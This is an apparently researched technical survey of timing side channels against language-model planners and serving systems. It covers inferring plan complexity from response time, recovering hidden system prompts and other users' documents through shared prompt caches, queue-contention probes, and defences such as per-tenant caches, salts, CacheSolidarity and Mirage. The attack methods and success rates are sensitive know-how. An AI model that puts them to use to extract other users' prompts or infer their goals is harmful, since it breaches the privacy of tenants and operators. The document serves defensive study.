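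| GAIA level | Fastest team | Second team | Slowest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 125 s, 5 steps | 202 s, 8 steps | 301 s, 12 steps |
| 2 | 209 s, 8 steps | 311 s, 11 steps | 474 s, 15 steps |
| 3 (hardest) | 360 s, 13 steps | 478 s, 16 steps | 622 s, 20 steps |

Across all three teams, tasks took an average of about 209 seconds at level 1 and 487 seconds at level 3. In every cell of the table, a step took between 25 and 32 seconds, so the times mostly reflect the number of steps. They cover whole tasks, including the wait for websites to respond, so planning time alone might show a different pattern.

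The table also shows that a single measurement can mislead, since the slowest team on an easy task took longer on average than the fastest team on a task of medium difficulty. Times for the same task could vary widely because teams found different routes to an answer, so a delay gives some information about the route as well as the goal. For example, to find the birthplaces of US presidents, one plan was to scroll through a long Wikipedia page, another was to jump directly to the relevant section, and a third was to use a different website and write a short program.

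Some of the extra time on the hardest tasks came from failure, because the system often stopped only after using up its permitted attempts. Long reasoning was also a sign of confusion in one case. When Zhang and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to combine the teams' answers, it tended to reason at such length that it confused itself.

Newer planners can make the total time even harder to interpret. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that breaks down a subtask only after the results it depends on have arrived. It hands out all ready subtasks, waits for that batch to finish, then plans again. If the plan cannot solve the task, the planner keeps the useful findings and builds a new plan. Each batch lasts about as long as its slowest subtask, so ten subtasks in parallel might take no longer than two. The total time would reveal more about the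 number of batches and the slowest subtask in each than about the size of the plan.

The researchers had full access to the agents' logs, so their studies do not make up for the lack of a direct experiment on a co-located planner. Such an experiment would need to include different goals whose plans are the same length, and easy goals on which the planner gets stuck. Otherwise, it could not show whether the observer had recognised the goal or only measured how much work the planner did.

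### A worked example with three kinds of plan

In a hypothetical example, a company's planner waits half a second, then writes 50 tokens a second. It produces three kinds of plan.

| Kind of plan | Share of plans | Tokens | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 200 | 4.5 s |
| Moderate | 25% | 800 | 16.5 s |
| Complex | 5% | 3,000 | 60.5 s |

An observer with a perfect clock can always tell which kind of plan the planner has written. The average amount of information this provides is the entropy of the three classes:

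$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \approx 0.36 + 0.50 + 0.22 = 1.08 \text{ bits}$$

A routine plan reveals only about 0.5 bits, because the observer would have expected one anyway, while a complex plan reveals about 4.3 bits.

All plans of the same kind take the same time, so an observer can learn only the kind of plan from the timing. Suppose the company has 1,000 possible plans, all equally likely, and 50 of them are complex. Identifying one plan among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. After a wait of 60.5 seconds, the observer knows the plan is one of the 50 complex ones, but those 50 are still equally likely, and a more precise clock would not narrow them further.

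If one routine plan in ten gets stuck in a loop and also takes 60.5 seconds, the average information falls only slightly, from 1.08 to 0.96 bits. But stuck routine plans then make up 7% of all plans, while complex plans make up 5%, so the chance that a plan taking 60.5 seconds is complex falls from 100% to 42%. A small drop in the average can therefore accompany a large loss of confidence about the rare plans that an observer cares about most.

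Knowledge from other sources can have the opposite effect. In the version without loops, suppose the observer knows from the company's calendar that the next goal is either to renew an office lease, which needs a routine plan, or to prepare a takeover bid, which needs a complex one. A wait of 60.5 seconds then identifies the takeover bid with certainty. If the two goals were instead a takeover bid and a factory closure, the same wait would not help the observer choose between them, because both need complex plans. Timing helps narrow down the goal only when the remaining candidates take different amounts of time to plan.

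A series of plans can reveal much more than a single plan. If the classes of successive plans are independent, ten plans reveal about 10.8 bits on average. But if the planner handles the same goal ten times and always writes the same kind of plan, an observer with a perfect clock learns nothing new after the first wait.

Real projects often fall between these extremes, because one plan leads to another. Suppose that preparing a takeover always produces one complex plan, then two moderate plans, then a routine one. One ordinary plan in 20 is complex, so a single wait of 60.5 seconds is fairly common. If the company's other plans arrive in random order, any given run of four will match the whole pattern only about once in 457 times:

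$$0.05 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.70 \approx 0.0022$$

An observer who knew the pattern could recognise the takeover from four delays, none of which would identify it alone. The observer would probably have to learn the pattern beforehand, by timing similar projects or running them on a copy of the same planner.

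## What a shared prompt cache reveals to other users

The delay before a planner delivers its plan shows roughly how much the planner wrote. A shared prefix cache can also reveal part of what the planner read. If another customer sends a prompt and the first token arrives unusually early, that confirms that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The customer times only its own requests, so it does not have to observe the planner. It can even send those requests after the planner has finished, as long as the stored results are still in memory.

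*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* estimates how much time a cache hit saves. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations on each prompt token, and an A100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, performs at most 312 trillion a second:

$$t_{\text{miss}} \approx \frac{14 \times 10^{9}}{312 \times 10^{12}} \text{ s} \approx 0.045 \text{ ms per token}$$

Loading a token's stored keys and values takes about 0.35 microseconds, less than a hundredth of the time needed to compute them. The time saved on one token is too small to notice over the internet, but the total saving grows with the length of the match and the size of the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the estimated saving is 0.45 milliseconds per token, so a match of 1,000 tokens saves almost half a second.

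### From one guess to a longer match

A single test shows whether anyone who shares the cache has recently sent a prompt that opens with the tested words. This helps an attacker who already has a short list of candidates, such as five companies that a rival might want to buy.

An attacker without a list of candidate prompts can work out the text in stages, because the cache reuses whatever part of a prompt's opening matches a stored one. Suppose the secret part is ten tokens long and each token has 50 plausible values. Guessing all ten at once would mean searching 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, possibilities. If the attacker can confirm each token before guessing the next, 50 × 10 = 500 guesses are enough. Using a language model to propose the most likely tokens first reduces the number further.

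Even if the attacker measures timing perfectly, a cache hit does not identify who sent the prompt, so a match on a popular template reveals almost nothing. The server also caches the attacker's own guesses, so a wrong guess looks like a hit the second time. To test the same guess again, the attacker must first evict it from the cache or wait for the server to discard it.

Some services also run a semantic cache, which stores whole replies and matches requests by meaning. It represents each request's meaning as a list of numbers. If that list is close enough to an earlier request's, the cache returns the earlier reply without running the model. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so the difference is easy to measure over the internet. An attacker can get a hit without knowing the victim's exact wording, but cannot recover that wording by guessing one word at a time. The attacker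 also receives the stored reply, which may reveal more about the victim than the timing does.

### What a planner's prompt could expose

Researchers have mostly tested these attacks on chatbots and document tools. There appear to be no tests on planners, but a planner's prompt seems well suited to these attacks because it is often long and much of it stays the same between requests. A typical prompt might start with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), followed by a list of tools, a template for the type of task, and the details of the goal. The cache matches from the first token onward, so an attacker has to match each part before testing the next.

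This order protects the goal only if the opening is hard to guess. Some planners run on open-source software whose default instructions anyone can read. An attacker who uses the same application as the victim may not need to guess the opening, because the application adds it to every request. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support service that inserts a customer's name and account number straight after its standing instructions. Another user of the service could then test possible names.

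A match on the system prompt would reveal the developer's instructions, including any business rules. A match on the tool list would show what the planner can do, such as transfer money or search a particular database. If the template also matches, someone has recently started that type of task, and the next field may contain the name of the client or the takeover target.

The plan is harder to recover. It may enter the cache if the planner resends its history at each step, but it comes after the goal, so an attacker would have to match the entire goal first.

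### Early attacks on prompts and documents

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* first measured whether an attacker could detect a match of one extra token. The researchers ran the SGLang serving engine on a machine with two A100s and timed a 70-billion-parameter model over a local network. With one measurement per token, they detected 88% of hits but misclassified 10% of misses as hits. With ten measurements per token, they detected 99% of hits and misclassified 0.3% of misses.

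They then tried to recover 200 hidden system prompts from a chatbot. They trained a smaller model on similar prompts to guess each next token, and used the timing test to accept or reject each guess. The reported success rate was 89.0%, with a false-positive rate of 4%. Each recovered token took 5.57 guesses on average. Each guess took 20 requests, half of them with a prompt known to miss the cache, so recovering a token took about 111 requests.

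The 89% applies to individual tokens, and the recovered passages were mostly short. Even the best 100 of the 200 prompts yielded an average of 11.58 tokens, about the length of a short sentence, and the longest recovered passage was 81 tokens. The attack stopped after 80 wrong guesses at a token, so it was limited more by how well the smaller model predicted the text than by the timing. The researchers had trained that model for only a few hours on one GPU, and a stronger one would probably recover more.

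The researchers also attacked GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, to find out whether a named person had a particular medical condition. In each of 500 rounds, the victim sent one request that mentioned both the person and the condition, along with four other requests. The attacker detected the link in 81.4% of rounds with one probe and in 95.4% with five differently worded probes. The average false-positive rate stayed below 6%, but that includes requests on unrelated subjects. When the victim had asked about the same person and a different condition, the attacker wrongly reported a match 11.6% of the time with one probe and 15.2% with five. The method is therefore better at showing that someone asked about the person's health than at identifying the condition.

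In another experiment, the researchers attacked DeepSeek's commercial service over the internet. They built a document summariser that sent all its users' requests through one DeepSeek account, which they describe as typical for such applications. The attacker had 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and tested whether another user had uploaded each one. The attack was 89% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Such a test could reveal that a law firm is working on a particular merger, but only to someone who already has the uploaded document. If a planner put a contract near the start of its prompt, the same kind of test could reveal that it was processing the contract.

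### Which customers share a cache

The same researchers tested which commercial services used caches in August 2024 by repeating requests and looking for faster replies. This method can detect a cache, but does not by itself show that unrelated customers share it.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested directly for cache sharing, using separate accounts for the victim and the attacker. They examined 17 providers in September and October 2024. For each test, they collected 250 response times for new prompts and 250 for prompts that shared their first 95% with one the victim had just sent. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters, so there was almost no chance that another customer had sent the same opening.

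Without a shared cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution. Gu and colleagues compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

F(t) is the share of replies that had arrived by time t, and D is the largest amount by which F(t) for the attempted hits exceeded F(t) for the other set. The researchers reported a cache only if chance would produce a D that large less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 response times in each set, that probability is approximately e^(−250D²), so D had to be at least about 0.27, or 27 percentage points. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of a cache, but the test could miss one that saves little time or rarely produces a hit.

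Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared the cache. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation. The researchers notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations and updating their documentation.

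CVE-2025-46570, the vLLM flaw with the low severity rating, is the same leak in software that operators run themselves. vLLM divides prompts into blocks of tokens and reuses a block only if the whole block and everything before it match. Longer matches were easier to detect in the advisory's tests, so larger blocks make a hit easier to detect, but an attacker must guess more tokens at once to get one. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* simulated a cache that shared text only in units of a fixed size. The attack recovered 91.5% of tokens when the unit was one token and 49.0% when it was four, and the number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471. Larger units slow an attacker down, but a short name inside a known template remains easy to guess.

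A gateway can cause its users to share a prompt cache even when the provider keeps each account's cache separate. OpenRouter forwards its users' requests to many model providers, normally under its own account with each provider. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no evidence of cache sharing between accounts that contacted the providers directly. Through OpenRouter's default service, however, one user's text produced cache hits for another at all three providers. These hits stopped when users supplied their own provider keys.

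Timing revealed the sharing only at Fireworks, where the average time to first token fell from 0.428 to 0.386 seconds. At Groq and OpenAI, the evidence came from a field in the reply that contains the number of prompt tokens read from the cache. It showed hits between users in 100% of tests at Groq and 4.8% at OpenAI. An attacker who can read this field does not need to measure timing, and delaying the reply would not hide the hit. A discount for cached tokens could also reveal the hit if the bill is detailed enough.

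Fahey tested only one gateway and one model per provider. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after he sent an invitation. It is unclear whether the company has since changed its service.

Major providers now restrict sharing, according to a list that Pennas and colleagues compiled largely from the providers' own documents.

| Service | Who can share a cache | Stated lifetime of cached text |
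|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in one organisation | 5–60 minutes |
| Anthropic | Users in one workspace, a division of an organisation | One session |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of one subscription | Not disclosed |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of one account or organisation | 5 minutes |
| Google Vertex AI | Users of one project | 1 minute to 30 days |
| vLLM | Everyone on the server, unless the operator separates them | No fixed limit |

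Fahey's direct tests support the entry for OpenAI and suggest that Groq and Fireworks also keep each account's cache separate. Neither source covers what Deep Infra, Lepton, Perplexity or Replicate currently do.

All the commercial services listed separate caches by account or by a division of an account. Users of an application that runs on one account can therefore still share a cache, as they did in the DeepSeek experiment, and so can the components of a company's multi-agent system. The provider's isolation protects a planner from users of other accounts but not necessarily from the company's other agents.

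### What makes a hit stand out

Whether an attacker can use a shared cache also depends on how clearly hits differ from misses. Pennas and colleagues measured this on vLLM with models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They expressed the result as the overlap between the two distributions of first-token times:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\left(f_{\text{hit}}(t), f_{\text{miss}}(t)\right)\,dt$$

At an overlap of 0, an attacker can always tell a hit from a miss with one measurement, and at an overlap of 1, timing doesn't help at all. If hits and misses are equally common, the best possible guess from one measurement is right with probability 1 − overlap/2, which is 70% at an overlap of 0.6.

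Cache hits were easier to recognise with larger models and longer matching prefixes, because a miss then requires more computation. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, recomputing the prompt took so little time that the timing difference between a hit and a miss was negligible. On larger models, the difference was clear even for fairly short prefixes.

Model size had a similar effect when Yan and Zhang repeated the token-recovery attack from *Early Bird* on SGLang. The attack recovered the hidden token in 92.4% of cases on a model with 14 billion parameters, 33.4% with 8 billion and 6.2% with 1.8 billion. The server handled only one request at a time in these tests, which favoured the attacker.

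A long prefix mainly helps an attacker who wants to confirm a whole prompt or document. When an attacker tries to extend a match by one name, the right and wrong guesses differ by only a few tokens, however long the prompt is. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* found that the time saved by one extra matching token stayed about the same for prompts of 1 to 200 tokens.

At high load, cache hits and misses were almost indistinguishable on every model Pennas and colleagues tested. As they sent more requests per second to a 13-billion-parameter model, waiting and batching took up more of the time to first token. A planner is therefore more exposed when its server is quiet, such as at night, than when it is busy.

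Faster hardware also narrows the timing difference between cache hits and misses. When Pennas and colleagues moved a 7-billion-parameter model from an A100 to the newer H100, misses took much less time and the difference shrank significantly. Some difference remained on the H100 at low load, and longer prompts or larger models can widen it again.

A small model or a fast GPU gives less protection if the server first handles the prompts that best match the cache. Yan and Zhang tested an attack that sends several guesses together and observes the order of the replies. With up to 10,000 guesses per token, it succeeded on 67.6% of tokens even on the 1.8-billion-parameter model, where the attack based on waiting time had mostly failed.

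### Separate caches and secret salts

The simplest defence is to give each tenant its own cache. A request then never hits text cached for another tenant, so the time to first token no longer reveals whether another tenant sent the same opening. This works if the operator assigns every request to the right tenant. People and programs that the operator treats as one tenant can still use timing to check for each other's prompts.

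A cache salt creates the same separation within one physical cache. The server adds an extra value, the salt, to the key it uses to look up each block, so identical prompts with different salts do not match. vLLM introduced optional salts after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570. The salt fails if an attacker can learn or choose the victim's value, and it protects only servers whose operators have turned it on. Unlike a salt, OpenAI's "prompt cache key" only influences which server receives a request, as Fahey points out. Two customers with different keys could still end up on the same server.

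In Yan and Zhang's tests, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time against either method. But both methods force the server to process shared text again for each tenant. With ordinary public prompts on the 14-billion-parameter model, the median time to first token rose by 44–46%. The performance loss depends on how much text tenants share. Pennas and colleagues found almost none when users repeated their own prompts but shared little with each other.

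### Isolating only some of the text

CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues built on vLLM, is designed to keep most cache sharing. It records which user created each cached block. When a different user's prompt matches the start of a cached one, the system flags the last block that the two prompts share. Other users can still reuse the cache up to that point, but not later blocks that belong to someone else.

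Suppose a planner has sent a template followed by the client name "Acme", and an attacker tries the same template with "Zenith". The template matches and the name does not, so the system flags the end of the template. If the attacker then tries "Acme", the server processes the name again even though it is already in memory, so the correct guess takes as long as a wrong one. The flag applies to everyone except the owner of the next block, so the planner can still reuse its own text, and the attacker gains nothing by opening another account.

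This leaves two gaps. A secret in the first block has no earlier block for the system to flag, and an attacker whose first guess is correct gets a hit before any flag exists. In four collections of real prompts, between 0.01% and 1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first block. On average, a simulated attacker could recover 3.24% of prompts on the first attempt. The attacker used BERT, an older and fairly small language model, so a current model would probably guess correctly more often.

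Pennas and colleagues also give a formal guarantee that an attacker's hits and misses do not depend on other users' data. It applies to requests that miss the first block and do not hit an unflagged block. As written, this guarantees little, because a request that misses the first block of a prefix cache misses every later block anyway. For the more common case, in which an attacker matches a template and tries to match the blocks after it, the evidence of protection comes from the design and the experiments.

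On average across the test workloads, performance stayed within 5–10% of a fully shared cache's. Waits for the first token were up to 30% shorter than with separate caches, and the checks added only 0.007 milliseconds per request.

Operators can save more by turning isolation off when noise already hides cache hits. In a ten-minute test, keeping isolation on whenever the timing distributions for hits and misses overlapped by less than about 60% stopped all attacks. Timings still leak some information at that threshold, since a guess from a single measurement at 60% overlap could be right 70% of the time. Pennas and colleagues recommend a threshold of 80–100% for medical, legal and other confidential uses.

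An alternative called SafeKV uses rules and language models to detect private information, and shares only text they classify as harmless. In Pennas and colleagues' tests, it protected 96.95% of prompts, compared with 96.12% for CacheSolidarity. It missed indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly". It was also slower, partly because its checking model competed with the main model for the same GPU. Yan and Zhang kept those checks from delaying requests and found no slowdown on public prompts, so SafeKV's speed depends heavily on how an operator runs it.

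### Mirage: hiding the hit instead of preventing it

Yan and Zhang's gateway defence, Mirage, lets all users share the cache and alters only the timing of replies. It relies on attackers usually having to try many continuations of the same opening. An attacker who tests one of 1,000 equally likely names learns only about 0.011 bits on average, because the guess is almost always wrong.

Mirage counts the new continuations that each user tries after a sensitive opening. By default, the first gets a normal reply, and a second soon afterwards triggers a delay. The gateway estimates how long a slow cache miss would currently take and holds the first token until then. It delays every later token by the same amount:

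$$e_i = a_i + \max(0, \tau - t)$$

Here a_i is when token i reaches the gateway, e_i is when the gateway releases it, t is the actual time to first token and τ is the target. If the first token is ready after 150 milliseconds and the target is 418, the gateway delays every token by 268 milliseconds. If it delayed only the first token, the tokens waiting behind it would leave in a burst, which could reveal the cache hit. Mirage also shuffles the order of replies when an attacker sends several guesses together.

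In the main tests, Mirage reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 0.4% or less. Yan and Zhang also adapted it to a semantic cache with 40 medical topics. There, it reduced how often an attacker identified the victim's topic among ten candidates from 96–99% of trials to 4–13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

The mathematical guarantee limits how much each delayed reply can reveal. If δ is the remaining statistical difference between hits and misses, an attacker learns at most δ bits per delayed probe. To recover a secret of H bits without error after one normal reply, which the formula treats as worth one bit, the attacker needs at least:

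$$k \ge 1 + \frac{H - 1}{\delta}$$

Yan and Zhang estimate δ at 0.06, which would mean at least 318 probes for a 20-bit secret. The estimate comes from a classifier that scored 0.53 on the 1.8-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 is chance. Another of their classifiers, which used only the gaps between tokens, scored 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model, which would give a δ of 0.26 and a minimum of 75 probes by the same calculation. These figures are rough, and a better classifier could lower the minimum further. The proof shows how security depends on δ, but it cannot guarantee that δ is small.

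It also assumes that Mirage recognises the opening as sensitive and counts all the attacker's guesses under it. An operator can ensure the opening is recognised by treating every private service as sensitive. Counting all the guesses together is harder if an attacker has many accounts, because each verified user gets a separate count and might get a new undelayed guess. A count shared by all users would prevent this, but in a stress test it delayed 93% of legitimate requests, which then took 87 milliseconds instead of 25.

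An attacker could also wait between guesses until the count fades. This attack recovered the secret 76.5% of the time in an idealised test that reset the count before every guess and kept the victim's text in the cache throughout. Yan and Zhang argue that other traffic would normally push the text out of the cache during such waits. Their argument is more convincing for a cache that keeps text for five minutes than for one that can keep it for 30 days.

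Mirage's main advantage appears when the server is busy. Yan and Zhang measured the time to first token, in milliseconds, for 64 tenants on an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Defence | Public text, 8 requests/s | Shared sensitive text, 8 requests/s | Shared sensitive text, 16 requests/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 86 | 542 |
| Mirage | 89 | 91 | 611 |
| Separate caches | 88 | 88 | 1,858 |
| SafeKV | 89 | 88 | 1,777 |

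At eight requests per second, the choice of defense hardly matters. At 16, separate caches and SafeKV overload the GPU because it has to process the shared text again for each tenant. Yan and Zhang did not test CacheSolidarity, so nobody has compared it with Mirage on the same system.

### The cost for a planner

These results come from tenants who share a lot of text, and a planner may lose less. Yan and Zhang give a formula for how much more work a server can handle if tenants share a cache:

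$$\frac{\text{capacity with sharing}}{\text{capacity without sharing}} = 1 + \frac{h\,p}{w}$$

Here h is the fraction of requests that would lose a hit from another tenant, p is the GPU time needed to reprocess the lost text, and w is the average GPU time per request with sharing. In one of their tests, the ratio was about 1.6. For a hypothetical planner that writes long plans, w might be 4 seconds. If half its requests lost a hit that saved 0.2 seconds, the ratio would be 1.025.

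A company that wants to keep its other agents from testing guesses about the planner's prompts could give the planner a separate workspace at Anthropic, or its own cache salt in vLLM. This would probably involve little loss of speed, because the planner could still reuse its system prompt and tool list from its earlier requests.

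## What sharing a queue or a processor reveals

A component can estimate how long a neighbour's planner works by sending small requests to the same server and timing the replies, which slow down when the planner starts and speed up when it stops. The component doesn't need to receive the plan or guess any of its text. Separate prefix caches don't prevent this, because the method doesn't need a shared one.

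### How one request slows another

Most serving engines work in steps, processing tokens up to a fixed limit in each step and then sending out any output. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, examined the code and documentation of mainstream engines, including vLLM and SGLang, and found that they admit waiting requests in order of arrival by default. On the GPU they used most, an Nvidia L40S, vLLM's limit was 2,048 tokens per step and a full step took about 156 milliseconds.

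If a planner sends an uncached prompt of 8,192 tokens, prefill fills four steps, and a request that arrives just after it waits at least 0.6 seconds. The extra wait reveals roughly how long the uncached part of the prompt was, but little about the length of the plan, because a planner that is decoding uses only one token of each step's limit and leaves room for new requests. The exception is when the server has run out of memory or reached its maximum number of requests, so new requests have to wait for another to finish.

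A neighbour who is already receiving a streamed reply sees a pause when the planner's prompt arrives. vLLM combines prefill and decoding in one step, so a large piece of prompt delays every reply in that step. SGLang runs prefill in separate steps, and replies in progress wait for them. Sun and Xiao measured the delay on vLLM by comparing new prompts with partly cached ones. When the cache let vLLM skip 256 to 4,096 tokens of prefill, 16 replies in progress received their next six tokens 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner.

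Decoding has a weaker but longer-lasting effect, because each extra request adds keys and values that every step has to load. On vLLM, *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* found a correlation above 0.9 between a client's own inter-token latency and the total memory used for keys and values when at least four requests ran at once. The slowdown lasts until the planner finishes, so it can reveal how long the plan took to write. But the client's latency depends on the total across all tenants, and one more plan may barely change it.

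Planners on separate GPUs don't share a queue or a batch with their neighbours, so the remaining channel is main memory, which Song and colleagues exploited. The attacker's reads slowed down only when the neighbour wrote to many areas of memory. A test program that kept rewriting a small area at the same speed produced almost no signal.

### Probing once a second

In an invented example, a small request takes 0.2 seconds when the server is idle and 0.5 seconds while the planner runs. An observer sends one at the start of every second. The planner starts at 3.4 seconds and finishes 16.5 seconds later, at 19.9.

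The request sent at 3 seconds is fast, those sent from 4 to 19 seconds are slow, and the one sent at 20 seconds is fast again. The observer can infer that the planner started between 3 and 4 seconds and stopped between 19 and 20, so it ran for 15 to 17 seconds. If the observer knows that this planner waits half a second and then writes 50 tokens a second, it can estimate that the plan has between 725 and 825 tokens; the true number is 800. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish the routine, moderate and complex plans in the earlier example, which took 4.5, 16.5 and 60.5 seconds.

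More frequent requests would narrow the range but also add to the load the observer is trying to measure. A single long streamed reply may work better, since each token provides another timing.

The example assumes a large slowdown. On a big server with continuous batching, a single plan would usually delay other requests much less. The observer's requests also have to reach the same copy of the model as the planner's. If a service spreads requests evenly over four copies, only one probe in four does, and the uncertainty about when the plan starts and ends grows to about four seconds for each.

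Other tenants cause a more serious problem. Suppose the planner writes two plans an hour and other tenants run 18 jobs an hour that take just as long and cause the same slowdown. Although the server is idle most of the time, nine out of ten of these jobs belong to other tenants. The observer can measure each slow period accurately and still not know whose job caused it.

Jobs also overlap. If other tenants' jobs start at random at an average rate of λ per second and last d seconds each, the chance that a plan of D seconds runs without any overlap is:

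$$P(\text{no overlap}) = e^{-\lambda (D + d)}$$

About 85% of plans run alone when there are 18 other jobs an hour (λ = 0.005), but only about 19% do when there are 180. When jobs overlap, the observer may see one long slowdown and mistake two ordinary jobs for a complex plan. If each job adds the same delay, the observer can tell how many jobs are running from the size of the delay, but not which tenants sent them.

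An observer who knows when the planner starts can avoid much of this confusion. A component that passes goals to the planner has this information even if the finished plan goes elsewhere. An outsider might be able to trigger the planner, for example by sending an email that it has to process. Without a known start time, the observer needs a pattern that other tenants are unlikely to produce, such as the same sequence of delays at the same time every night.

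### What scheduling theory predicts

Researchers studied this problem in routers and processors years before language-model servers existed. *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) describes an earlier experiment with a home internet connection. An attacker in another house sent evenly spaced test messages to the victim's router and timed the replies. The delays rose and fell with the victim's web traffic.

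Their model has one processor, a victim called Alice and an attacker called Bob. The processor handles one job at a time in order of arrival. Bob sends tiny jobs at short, regular intervals. If his previous job is still in the system when he sends the next one, the amount of Alice's work between them is:

$$X_k = t'_k - t'_{k-1} - s_k$$

Here t′ₖ is when Bob's job k finishes and sₖ is the time that job needs. He subtracts the time his own job needs from the gap between two finishing times, and the remainder is the time spent on Alice's jobs. If his previous job has already finished, he compares the new job's delay with its normal length instead. When Alice's jobs are all the same size, Bob can work out exactly how many she sent in each interval. His jobs can be as small as he likes, so a limit on his total use of the processor would not stop him.

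*An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) measures privacy by Bob's remaining uncertainty and also concludes that serving jobs in order of arrival gives Alice no privacy. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (2014) extends the warning to schedulers that never stay idle while a job is waiting. These schedulers minimize delays, but they inevitably leak information because the time one user doesn't need goes straight to another.

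Fixed time slots remove the leak. With two users, the processor could reserve odd slots for Alice and even slots for Bob, and do nothing when the owner of a slot has no work. Bob's delays then don't depend on what Alice does. But each of m users can use at most 1/m of the processor, even when everyone else is idle.

Kadloor and colleagues also propose a compromise in which the scheduler reserves slots in proportion to each user's recent demand and updates the shares only occasionally. Bob may learn Alice's total demand over a long period, but little about when she sent each job. The researchers' formulas give the average time to complete a job, including waiting. The results below are for two users who need 20% and 45% of the processor, measured in units of one job's length.

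| Scheduling rule | What Bob can learn about Alice's jobs | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | When she sends them and how many | 1.9 |
| Fixed equal slots | Nothing beyond what he already knew | 8.4 |
| Slots in proportion to demand | Roughly her total per adjustment period | 5.3 |

Fixed slots do badly here mostly because the busier user needs 45% of the processor and has only 50% reserved, so long queues build up. Proportional slots avoid this, but the scheduler needs time to estimate each user's demand, so they work poorly for a user with short bursts of activity, such as a planner that is idle for most of an hour and then works for a minute.

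Another option is to collect jobs for a period T and then serve them user by user. If Bob estimates Alice's activity in intervals of length c, his average squared error is at least 1 − c/T times what it would be if he guessed from her average rate alone. To keep his error at 80% or more of that level for one-second intervals, the server has to collect jobs for five seconds at a time. On a lightly loaded server, this delays each job by 2.5 seconds on average.

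The theory only partly fits language-model servers. It assumes the processor handles one job at a time, but these servers decode many replies together. It fits prefill better, since a long prompt can fill whole steps and delay everything queued behind it. The theory also assumes only two users, so Bob always knows that the extra work is Alice's.

### Measurements that reveal more than activity

By 2025, researchers had used competition for resources inside a single GPU to identify websites, recover cryptographic keys and copy neural networks. Several experiments from 2026 tested language models, and some revealed details of the victim's request as well as when the model was busy.

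Sun and Xiao used the queue to find out whether another tenant had recently sent a particular text. The attacker sends a burst of small requests, with a probe in the middle that begins with that text. If the probe hits a shared cache, every request behind it in the queue moves forward. On an idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind the probe finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. On a busy server, the attacker ignores absolute times and counts how many of its requests finish in each step.

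An attacker's "advantage" is the chance of reporting a match when one exists, minus the chance of reporting a match when none does. With real traffic replayed at up to half the server's capacity, a single probe reached an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. But the probe's own response time gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity. Busy servers therefore protect cached prompts less than the earlier cache experiments suggested.

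The attack is short enough to avoid most interference from other tenants. The burst for a 1,024-token text lasts about a tenth of a second, and when other tenants send 2.27 requests a second, there is an 80% chance that none arrives in that time. An observer timing a 16.5-second plan encounters far more of their traffic.

In one test, the victim questioned a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages before answering. The attacker tried to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first, and was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. The attacker knew when the victim asked each question, which made the task easier. A planner that retrieves documents could reveal part of its task in the same way, though the attacker would again need its own copy of each document.

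Delaying only the reply that hit the cache did not help, because the requests behind it still finished early and the attacker's advantage was 0.96 to 0.99. Mirage also delays replies, so it may have the same weakness. The flags that CacheSolidarity places on shared text created a new leak, which gave the attacker an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. Giving each account its own cache or secret salt stops this attack.

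Song and colleagues' memory attack needs no shared cache, but it recovers less specific information. Their correlation of 0.99 came from replies whose lengths they had set in advance. When the model could end its replies naturally, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to 0.71–0.80. The attack could also sort replies into short, medium and long, but on most models it did no better than a simple measure of how busy the neighbour was.

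Its results on refusals varied between models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack distinguished refusals from answers in two of three runs, with balanced accuracies (the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers) of 65% and 82%. It failed on Llama and found nothing on Mistral, which rarely refused. Detecting a refusal reveals something about the content of a request, but not about a plan, because a planner that refuses a goal doesn't produce one.

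Planning agents would be hard to target with this attack. It could not separate requests a second or less apart, and agents often send the next request almost immediately, so an observer might see a series of planning steps as one long period of activity. The vulnerable setup is also slow. One of the attacked models wrote about three tokens a second because it kept part of its data in main memory, and it would take more than four minutes to write an 800-token plan.

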